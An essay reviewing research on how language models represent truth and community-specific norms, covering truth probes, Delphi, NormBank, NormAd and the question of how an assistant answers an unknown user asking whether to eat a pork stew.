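Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

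Researchers trained a very small model on invented sequences of two facts, in which the answers were either both right or both random. The model memorised the right answers within about 1,000 batches of training, but its activity separated true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500. Around the same time, it began to give the right second answer less probability when the first had been wrong. Llama 3, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, behaved similarly, giving the correct last word of a sentence about 4.5 times as much probability after true sentences as after false ones.

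Their evidence that real texts cluster in this way is weaker. In a collection of news articles, pairs of events labelled as certainly false appeared in the same article twice as often as expected by chance. But that label marks events that did not happen, and an article can truthfully report that a vote did not take place.

In the small model's world, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often in training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise suggests that truth probes capture an overlap between fact and widely accepted belief. The distinction between fact and accepted belief makes no difference for the capital of France, but it matters for pork, because a model's training texts may contain more Christian recipes than Islamic sermons, and counting them wouldn't show who is right.

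The same incentive could produce a different kind of signal for norms, although Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test this. A page that forbids pork and wine probably follows Islamic law throughout, so a model that infers this will predict the page's other rules better. Working out whether the law is correct wouldn't improve those predictions further.

### What researchers have found about norms inside models

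No published study seems to have applied a truth probe to sentences whose truth depends on an unstated norm system. Several come close.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 models using 227 pairs of short phrases, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally and others in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. The researchers copied the activity of model components from one phrase to the other to find which components most affected each model's moral verdicts. These components contributed as much to verdicts about manners or prudence as to moral ones. Yet when asked what a pair was "a matter of", each model chose the same standard as human annotators 81 to 92% of the time. So the models had information about the kind of norm but largely reached their verdicts without it.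 The phrases in the study made the standard fairly obvious, whereas "I should not eat pork" has the same words in a sermon and a diet guide.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses probes to separate sentences on a moral theme from neutral ones, with one probe for each of six themes, including care, fairness and sanctity. A sanctity probe might therefore give the same reading for "Eating pork defiles you" and "Eating pork does not defile you".

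In *The Culture Within* (2026), Arif, Danisman and colleagues asked three models for advice in situations from 75 countries. For example, a host in Indonesia usually puts a wrapped present aside to open later. When the prompt named only the country, 58 to 75% of the models' answers fitted the local custom. When the prompt stated the opposite custom as fact, only 16 to 43% did. The researchers then blocked the false statement inside a Llama model while it was answering, and the share rose from 18% to 58%, almost the same as when the prompt stated no custom. The model had the right information but followed the prompt. It also took in true and false statements of custom at the same layers.

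When no country was named, the models' answers matched the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points better than those of the other countries. A model may therefore interpret a passage with no clue to its norms according to American food customs. Arif and colleagues also trained probes, but to predict whether a model would resist a false statement about a custom, not whether a "should" sentence is true.

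### What the speaker believes

The probe's reading for Yusuf's remark might also reflect what Yusuf thinks. People who build probes have long known of this risk. One method uses no labelled examples and only requires that the scores of a statement and its negation add up to one. Its critics noted that a character's beliefs can meet that condition as well as the facts can. According to Schouten and colleagues, Wentao Zhu and others deliberately trained simple probes on short stories in 2024 and could read both what the main character believed and what was actually true.

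Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin. The study used falsehoods that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and others they would have rejected. After training on in-character answers, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the right identity 98% of the time. But the scores of falsehoods its character believed rose by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The direction that separated believed from rejected falsehoods was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. A model can apparently distinguish what Darwin would believe from what is true.

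In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found much larger changes. After they gave a Gemma model a conversation in which it had supposedly praised the spiritual power of chakras, its internal activity classed false answers about chakras as factual and true ones as not factual. The classification of answers about basic science stayed roughly the same. These results may conflict with those of Sturgeon and colleagues partly because the models in that study played a character but had not usually argued for the claims being tested.

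Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction separating ethical from unethical answers reversed when they told the model it was "opposite day", so a direction found with moral questions can also depend on the conversation. They also found that science-fiction stories shifted the factual direction far less than conversations in which the model played a role. Yusuf's novel might therefore change a reading less than a request to write the next line as Yusuf would.

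### Three explanations for one high reading

Suppose a researcher runs the sermon through a model and the probe gives "I should not eat pork" a high score. There are at least three explanations:

- The sentence is true under the norms of the passage, because Islamic law forbids the preacher pork.
- The preacher believes it.
- Most texts say that Muslims should not eat pork.

In the sermon, all three explanations hold, so the score can't distinguish between them. It can't in the diet guide either. Even Yusuf probably believes that Islamic law forbids him to eat pork, although he eats it. A researcher who concludes from any of these cases that the model itself disapproves of eating pork is adding a fourth explanation, which the score gives no reason to prefer.

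Removing the passage doesn't help, because a probe with only two answers still has to classify the bare sentence as true or false, even though the speaker and the relevant norms are unspecified. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise such probes for this and train one with a third answer, "neither". They found a separate signal for it in the models they tested. Their examples are about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so it is an open question whether a "should" without a norm system produces the same signal.

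### A monk, a cook and two dishes

A better test would use passages in which the three explanations come apart. There is a model for this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), where one short text gives an object's real colour and a different colour that somebody believes it to be. Asked simply for the colour, the models tend to give the real one. The following passage, which is invented, adapts the idea to norms:

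"The rule of Brother Anselm's order forbids pork and allows lentils. Anselm remembers it correctly. He likes to tease the cook, and he doesn't believe half of what he tells her. She asks how the rule applies to his supper. He answers, 'I should not eat pork.'"

The cook's question determines which norm system applies, and the teasing keeps his answer from revealing what he believes. The researcher can swap the two foods in the first sentence, replace "correctly" with "the wrong way round", and change the last word to "lentils". Combining these changes gives eight passages with almost the same words. Warnings against eating pork are far more common in texts than warnings against eating lentils, so changing the last word varies how well the passage matches what most texts say. The scores in the table are made up.

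| The rule forbids | Anselm remembers it | He says he should not eat | True by the rule | He believes it | Most texts say it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pork | correctly | pork | yes | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| pork | the wrong way round | pork | yes | no | yes | 0.8 |
| lentils | correctly | pork | no | no | yes | 0.3 |
| lentils | the wrong way round | pork | no | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| lentils | correctly | lentils | yes | yes | no | 0.7 |
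| lentils | the wrong way round | lentils | yes | no | no | 0.6 |
| pork | correctly | lentils | no | no | no | 0.1 |
| pork | the wrong way round | lentils | no | yes | no | 0.2 |

Each explanation holds in four rows and fails in four. To measure its influence, the researcher subtracts the average score where it fails from the average where it holds. The difference is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for truth by the rule, 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 for Anselm's belief, and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for what most texts say. This imaginary probe's scores depend mostly on the rule and somewhat on what most texts say.

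The word "pork" alone might account for the 0.2. To check, the researcher should also score "I may eat pork" and "I may eat lentils" after the same passages. If the word alone raises the score, it would raise the scores of both pork sentences equally, and the effect would disappear when she subtracts one from the other. She should also add an irrelevant sentence about the weather to some passages. If that sentence changes the score as much as changing the rule does, as Schouten and colleagues' results suggest it might, the probe isn't good enough for the test.

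The probe should be trained on ordinary facts, such as the capitals of countries, because a probe trained on the monastery passages might just learn the labels the researcher chose. The instructions should stay the same throughout, since *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that asking a model to assess correctness changes the truth direction. The test also needs many communities and foods rather than a single monk, with some in sermons and some in novels.

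Even a clear result would not show whether the model uses the signal. To test this, the researcher could push the model's activity along the probe's direction and let the model continue the story. If the signal concerns the rule, pushing it towards "false" should make the abbot less likely to scold Anselm for eating the pork. If it concerns Anselm's belief, the push should affect whether he feels guilty about eating it.

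Even a probe that followed the rule perfectly wouldn't reveal the model's own view of pork. It would give just as high a score to a gangster's line "I should not talk to the police" in a Mafia novel.

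## Delphi and later AI systems: one verdict for everyone or one for each community

Researchers can train a model to state moral verdicts instead of looking for them with truth probes. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put such a model, Delphi, on a public website. Visitors typed in an act and got a short judgement. Delphi labelled "killing a bear" wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. Visitors didn't have to say who they were or which norms they had in mind.

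### 1.7 million judgements

To build Delphi, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues combined five existing datasets into a collection of about 1.7 million judgements (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Most of the judgements came from a dataset based on everyday situations from an advice column, short stories and two Reddit forums, including "Am I the Asshole?". Crowd workers, people paid for small tasks online, wrote rules of thumb about these situations, such as that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. A smaller dataset deliberately left out divisive topics such as capital punishment.

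Delphi learned to label each act good, bad or discretionary and to add a phrase such as "it's rude". None of the three labels means that the verdict depends on who is eating. "Discretionary" means that the choice is up to the individual, which is how a Lutheran sees eating pork but not how an observant Muslim sees it.

On new examples, Delphi's answers were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 82.8% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model of the time that had been shown 30 examples. The 92.8% is the average of two scores based on crowd workers' judgments of whether Delphi's wording was plausible. When Delphi had to choose among the three labels, its choice matched the dataset's 80.4% of the time. In both cases, "right" meant agreeing with people who were mostly American.

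Visitors could sometimes get another community's verdict by naming the place. Delphi rated greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. But it labeled the same greeting "okay" in Qatar, where a kiss may be inappropriate, and eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive. When Delphi had no information about a place, it gave the American verdict without indicating this.

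Adding the word "should" to a statement could also change Delphi's answer. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people and checked whether Delphi agreed with statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". It disagreed with 1.3% of these statements, but with only 0.2% when they were reworded to say that people *should* have the right. The model apparently treated the first wording partly as a description of how the world is.

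The public found stranger errors. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also got it to produce racist and pro-genocidal statements. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to tick three boxes before asking a question.

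### Two reasons not to drink coffee

Better training can reduce errors of that kind. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that the task itself is a mistake and that such a model would be unsafe however accurate it was.

In one example from Talat and colleagues, Delphi answered "you shouldn't" both to "Drinking coffee if you're Mormon" and to the same question about being pregnant. The first answer presumably rests on a religious rule and the second on medical advice. Talat and colleagues also note, citing Kratzer, that "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about what I want, what would serve my goals or what the rules require. They count only the last as ethical.

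Delphi's "you shouldn't" is true in both cases, but it can cause problems for someone who has to act on it without knowing the reason. A visitor who types "if you're Mormon" knows which rules he is asking about, but a host might learn only that two guests shouldn't drink coffee. The host might then offer both of them decaffeinated coffee, which suits the pregnant guest but which many Mormons also avoid. The host also wouldn't know that the pregnant guest will probably drink coffee again next year.

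Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgements, because they think it treats the majority's opinion as correct. A crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox can be very close, because the ox has a weight that somebody can check. They think moral questions have no answer of that kind. In some parts of Europe, a majority is prejudiced against Roma people, and a model trained on judgements from those places could repeat the prejudice as a moral verdict. People change such views by arguing with each other, but they can't argue with an average. No particular person is responsible for the verdict either, since the crowd workers never saw the question.

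Averaging also works poorly for food rules. Suppose 100 people judge "eating pork", and three of them say it is wrong because their religion forbids it. The majority verdict is "it's okay". If the same three then ask the model about their own dinner, they get the same verdict. But that verdict is about whether other people may eat pork, not a majority ruling on a question that all 100 share.

### A survey or a sermon?

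In a revised version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi describes people's moral beliefs and doesn't tell anyone what to do. They compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their values since 1981. The researchers who run that survey publish the answers without endorsing them.

Delphi's output did not read like a survey's, though the comparison is fair to what Jiang and colleagues intended. A survey reports what share of people in a certain country disapprove of something, whereas Delphi printed "it's wrong". A phrase like "most American annotators say" would have made the statement a detached one, and leaving it out encouraged visitors to read the statement as a committed one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the risk that people will treat such a system as a moral authority.

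Delphi's developers defended averaging by replying that their method doesn't depend on whether objective moral truths exist. They argued that if such truths exist, averaging many people's judgements might approach them, as averaging many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. If not, the judgements are still raw material for building a morality. But averaging improves the guesses only if everyone is looking at the same jar. A Muslim who says that he shouldn't eat pork and a Lutheran who says that he may are both right about their own cases, so averaging their answers gives the wrong answer for both.

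Talat and colleagues had also said that conflicting judgements can't yield a coherent ethics. Jiang and colleagues call this a philosophical error, since moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. They are right about the method, but Delphi carried out only the first half of it, as its makers admit.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is the revised journal version of the paper and makes more modest claims. According to the new abstract, Delphi predicts the judgements of US participants, and the text describes the crowd workers as mainly educated and white. The paper still reports the figure of 92.8%, now as the rate at which Delphi matches those workers' labels. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples.

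The new version also responds to the coffee example, though not by name. Jiang and colleagues cite psychologists who deny any coherent line between moral and conventional norms, and say they therefore included a wide range of judgements. That is a reasonable way to choose data, but the lack of a sharp line between kinds of norm doesn't justify discarding information about which norm a judgement rests on.

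A hybrid version of Delphi checks verdicts against ten general rules, such as "do not kill", which the philosopher Bernard Gert proposed as a common morality. Given an act such as genocide "for the greater good", the program compares Delphi's judgements of the whole act and of its parts with what the rules imply, and looks for the answer with the fewest contradictions. This improved accuracy on deliberately difficult questions by 3.7% but reduced it on ordinary ones by 2%. Gert's rules are the same for everybody, so they wouldn't help the program judge what a Muslim visitor should eat.

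### Adding the setting, the role and the country

Researchers usually build a dataset of norms by describing a situation and asking what people should do in it. For *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) instead gave American crowd workers an act and a place, and asked for circumstances in which the act would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, spitting at the dentist's is unexpected from the dentist, and also from a patient who is still checking in.

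The result contains about 155,000 norms for 70,000 situations. Each norm depends on an average of 2.6 conditions, such as the place or a person's role, age, religion or diet. These conditions have to be judged together. For example, it is okay for a waiter to drink soda, and usually okay to drink soda while working, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working.

Because its conditions include religion, the dataset can represent a rule that applies only to Muslims, which Olson and Forbus's model of the Flarps could not do directly. But the dataset doesn't record whose rule it is. If eating beef is "unexpected" for a Muslim visitor to a Hindu temple, the reason is the temple's norms, not the visitor's. The label "unexpected" also covers both what people forbid and what they merely seldom do.

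Evaluators found 82.5% of the entries sensible but only about half fully correct. Ziems and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement between workers to differences in what they know. For example, one worker marked honouring one's ancestors at the Cambodian New Year as normal, while another, apparently unfamiliar with the custom, marked it as unexpected.

Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, tested how much context a model needs. They took norms of etiquette from 75 countries and used GPT-4 to write 2,633 short stories that don't name a country. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party. The model has to say whether this is acceptable, and gets one of three kinds of help:

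- The country, here Egypt.
- The country and a general value, here appreciation of the host's effort.
- The rule itself, here that guests should leave a little food to show that there was plenty.

When the rule is supplied, it is clear that Michael has broken it. The best models still answered fewer than 82% of such questions correctly, compared with 95.6% for two graduate students. When given a country and a value instead, the models answered fewer than 60% correctly. People answered over 90% correctly, though in a small test with stories from only three countries. The models did better on English-speaking and European countries than on countries such as Saudi Arabia.

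A third of the story types were neutral: the character neither follows nor breaks the norm. The models had particular trouble with these and with violations, and did better on acceptable behaviour. Rao and colleagues suspect that models tend to agree with whatever text they are given. The trouble with neutral stories matters for scope, because a model that fails to identify when a rule is irrelevant will apply it too widely.

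Asking a model in the local language does not solve the problem. Rao and colleagues cite several studies in which models did no better on a culture's norms when prompted in a language associated with that culture than when prompted in English. Language is also a poor guide to a speaker's norms, since an Arabic speaker may be a Christian who eats pork.

Context has to come from somebody who has it, and *ClarifyDelphi* (2022) describes a system that asks for it. The system is trained to prefer questions whose answers could change the verdict. If somebody asks about eating a pork chop, "Do you keep any dietary rules?" is a better question than "Was it expensive?", because a yes to the first could turn "it's okay" into "you shouldn't", while the price probably wouldn't change the verdict. The researchers also published more than 30,000 such questions and found that the first two questions usually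 bring out the context that matters most.

### What more recent models assume about people

Models have improved a great deal since Delphi and *NormAd*, but a question without context still gets an answer that suits some people better than others. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models' answers about rules of thumb with those of 100 people. The models agreed more closely with younger and higher-income participants. A hundred people is a small sample to divide by age, gender and income, so the exact pattern may not be reliable. Arif and colleagues found a similar tilt towards English-speaking countries.

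The natural remedy is for the model to work out who it is dealing with. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (Mothilal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do this carefully. The researchers gave models 2,457 insulting or prejudiced texts and asked what sort of person would find each one acceptable and, in a separate test, what sort would not. The texts contain no information about any reader, so the researchers count "Unknown", which the prompt allowed, as the only justified answer.

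The table shows how often some of the models described a person anyway. The last column is the average number of characteristics, such as sex, nationality and religion, in a model's descriptions of people in the first test.

| Model | Described who would accept the text | Described who would reject it | Characteristics per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 83% | 100% | 6.4 |
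| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 86% | 98% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 90% | 1.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, with reasoning | 2% | 21% | 1.0 |

Some of the first three models' answers were poor guesses about who would accept a text. For texts attacking Muslims, 44% of the responses named Muslims among those who would find the text acceptable, and only 16% named non-Muslims. The word "Muslim" in the text seems to have been enough to make the models name Muslims. Other answers could be defended as guesses at the most likely reader, which people also make, since more men than women may well accept an insult to women. When Mothilal and colleagues reminded the models more plainly that they could answer "Unknown", GPT-5.1 described people much less, but most models still did so to some extent.

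OLMo's results suggest that a model can avoid guessing, although one that nearly always answers "Unknown" may also give that answer when it has good evidence. The test can't show whether it would, because none of the texts contain such evidence.

### "Should I eat this?"

Suppose an unknown user sends an assistant a photograph of a dish and asks, "Should I eat this?" The assistant recognises it as a pork stew, but the user doesn't know what is in it. The assistant has four options.

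When a user asks whether to eat a dish that contains pork, an AI system can assume a default and say, "Yes, it looks delicious." It can infer a community from a cue such as the name on the account, and tell a user called Yusuf that his religion forbids it. It can give a conditional answer, such as "It's pork, so not if you avoid that. Otherwise it's fine." Or it can ask, "Is there anything you don't eat?"

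These numbers are invented. Of 1,000 users who send this question, 60 keep a religious rule against pork, 40 are vegetarians, 20 have medical advice to avoid it, and 880 have no objection. Guessing from names picks out 45 of the 60 and 25 people who have no objection to pork. All users follow their own rules once they know what the dish is, and they answer questions truthfully.

| Option | Eat pork against their own rule | Wrongly told what their religion forbids | Other costs |
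|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 120 | 0 | none |
| Guess from the name | 75 | 25 | unexplained differences between users |
| Conditional answer | 0 | 0 | everybody reads one more sentence |
| Question | 0 | 0 | 1,000 people have to reply, 880 of them needlessly |

The conditional answer works best because most users need only one fact, that the stew is pork. Once the assistant has told them, they can apply their own norms, which they know better than it does. Raz's warning to the vegetarian worked in the same way.

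Guessing from the name does worse than the conditional answer even when the guess is correct. The 45 people would have learned as much from a conditional answer prompted by the word "pork" alone. The assistant tells the other 25 what their faith requires, when they may be Christians, atheists or Muslims who have decided to eat pork. The reply also stays on the screen for anyone to read, and in some countries people are in danger if others learn that they belong to a certain religion or have left it. As with Raz's Catholic expert, even a correct guess about religion doesn't settle what the user meant, because Yusuf may be asking about his cholesterol.

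Sometimes, though, the user has told the assistant which rules he means, for example by writing earlier that he keeps halal or by asking whether he may eat the stew after sunset in Ramadan. Giving him the general conditional answer would then be obtuse.

The case for the default is stronger than the table suggests. "Should I eat this?" often isn't a question about dietary rules. A user who sends a photograph of a chop that is pink in the middle probably wants to know whether it is safe, and would find a remark about religion odd. An assistant also has to rely on a default when it has no information about the user and no room for a conditional answer. But a user who gets "yes" can't tell whether the assistant considered his rules or assumed he had none.

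Conditional answers become clumsy when several rules apply to one dish. For a beef stew with red wine and cream, the assistant would have to mention Hindus, Muslims, Jews and vegetarians, and would still leave out somebody with a milk allergy. Conditional answers also don't help a user who doesn't know his own rules, such as the Orthodox Jew who consulted the Catholic. In these cases it is worth asking the user a question, and "Is there anything you don't eat?" is better than "What is your religion?" because it gets the useful information without asking him to disclose his religion.

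An assistant that orders lunch for the user can't order conditionally, so it has to ask, use the information it has, or pick something that nearly everybody can eat. The last option is also a default, but it rarely breaks anyone's rule. A lentil salad would suit most of the 1,000 users but would disappoint those who hoped for pork.

### What two developers have written

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that words such as "good" and "ethical" carry their ordinary meaning unless the text says otherwise, with whatever status the correct theory of ethics gives them. This leaves open whether invariantism, contextualism or another account of the moral "should" is correct. If "wrong" turns out to refer to a single standard, Claude's "wrong" would refer to it too.

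The same document says that answering within a framework isn't dishonest if the context makes clear that the framework is being presumed. Explaining what a religious teaching means to believers, for example, doesn't imply endorsing it. So if Yusuf asks what Islam says about pork, Claude can make the detached statement that he shouldn't eat it. The rule doesn't cover the answer to the unknown user with the stew, because the context doesn't make clear which framework is being presumed.

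The 2025 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec has no rule about frameworks quite like this. The nearest rules are to describe significant views fairly when a topic has several, and to state assumptions or ask a question when a request is ambiguous. Stating an assumption is close to giving the conditional answer, and is often enough for the stew. Anthropic's rule addresses the risk that a hearer will mistake a report of somebody's norms for the model's own opinion, while OpenAI's rules address the risk of leaving out a view or misreading a request. An assistant could follow either company's rules and still have to decide which community's rules the user meant.

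### When a community's standard is a bad one

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) make a more radical proposal. They want many systems, each adapted by the community that uses it, instead of one assistant for everybody. They argue that what is appropriate differs so much between settings that a single standard would please nobody. For example, a program that helps comedians write jokes should be able to swear, but one that teaches in a kindergarten should not.

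In the theory of Leibo and colleagues, people learn what is appropriate from patterns of approval and disapproval. A norm is behaviour that strangers in a community conventionally encourage, or whose opposite they discourage. Leibo and colleagues reject the idea that people's moral disagreements would disappear if everyone knew more and thought longer. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, they doubt that the moralities of different cultures share an underlying core. Each person has the whole morality of their own culture and feels its local rules as strongly as those it shares with other cultures. They argue that societies hold together through courts, customs and compromises that keep such disagreements from escalating, and that AI should help with that.

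This describes the stew well. A Muslim and a Lutheran can eat together for years without agreeing on whether God cares about pork.

The obvious objection is that some communities have terrible norms. If appropriate behaviour is whatever a community approves of, then an assistant adapted to a slaveholding town would help catch runaways and treat objecting as bad manners. The theory would provide no basis for judging the town wrong.

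Leibo and colleagues accept part of this. They write that "appropriate" doesn't line up neatly with "morally good", and give slavery as an example of something people once considered appropriate and now find abhorrent. They could add that criticism doesn't need a neutral standpoint. An abolitionist can condemn slavery from within her own morality without first proving that every culture shares it. That explains how people criticise a town from outside, but not why the town's own assistant should ever side with the abolitionist.

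The theory does contain a standard that could be used to judge a community's norms. Leibo and colleagues call some appropriate behaviour pathological because it damages "collective flourishing", meaning cooperation, adaptation and growth in a society as a whole. They also insist that people who lose a dispute must remain part of society. Enslaved people had lost every dispute and had no say in the next one. But a standard that applies to every community is something like the shared objective that Leibo and colleagues wanted to do without.

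The assistant can avoid part of the problem by distinguishing between stating a norm and acting on it. It can tell a historian that Roman law let a master sell a slave's child, and tell Yusuf that Islamic law forbids pork, without deferring to anybody. It starts to defer when it recommends acting on the norm or helps someone do so.

For those cases, one could propose that an assistant go along with a community's rules as long as they bind only people who accept them. This would let the Muslim refuse pork and the Lutheran eat it, and would rule out helping the slaveholder. The proposal is attractive but not neutral. A strict parent who expects a doubting teenager to keep the family's dietary laws would reject it, and so would the vegetarian, who thinks the pig's interests matter as well as the diner's.
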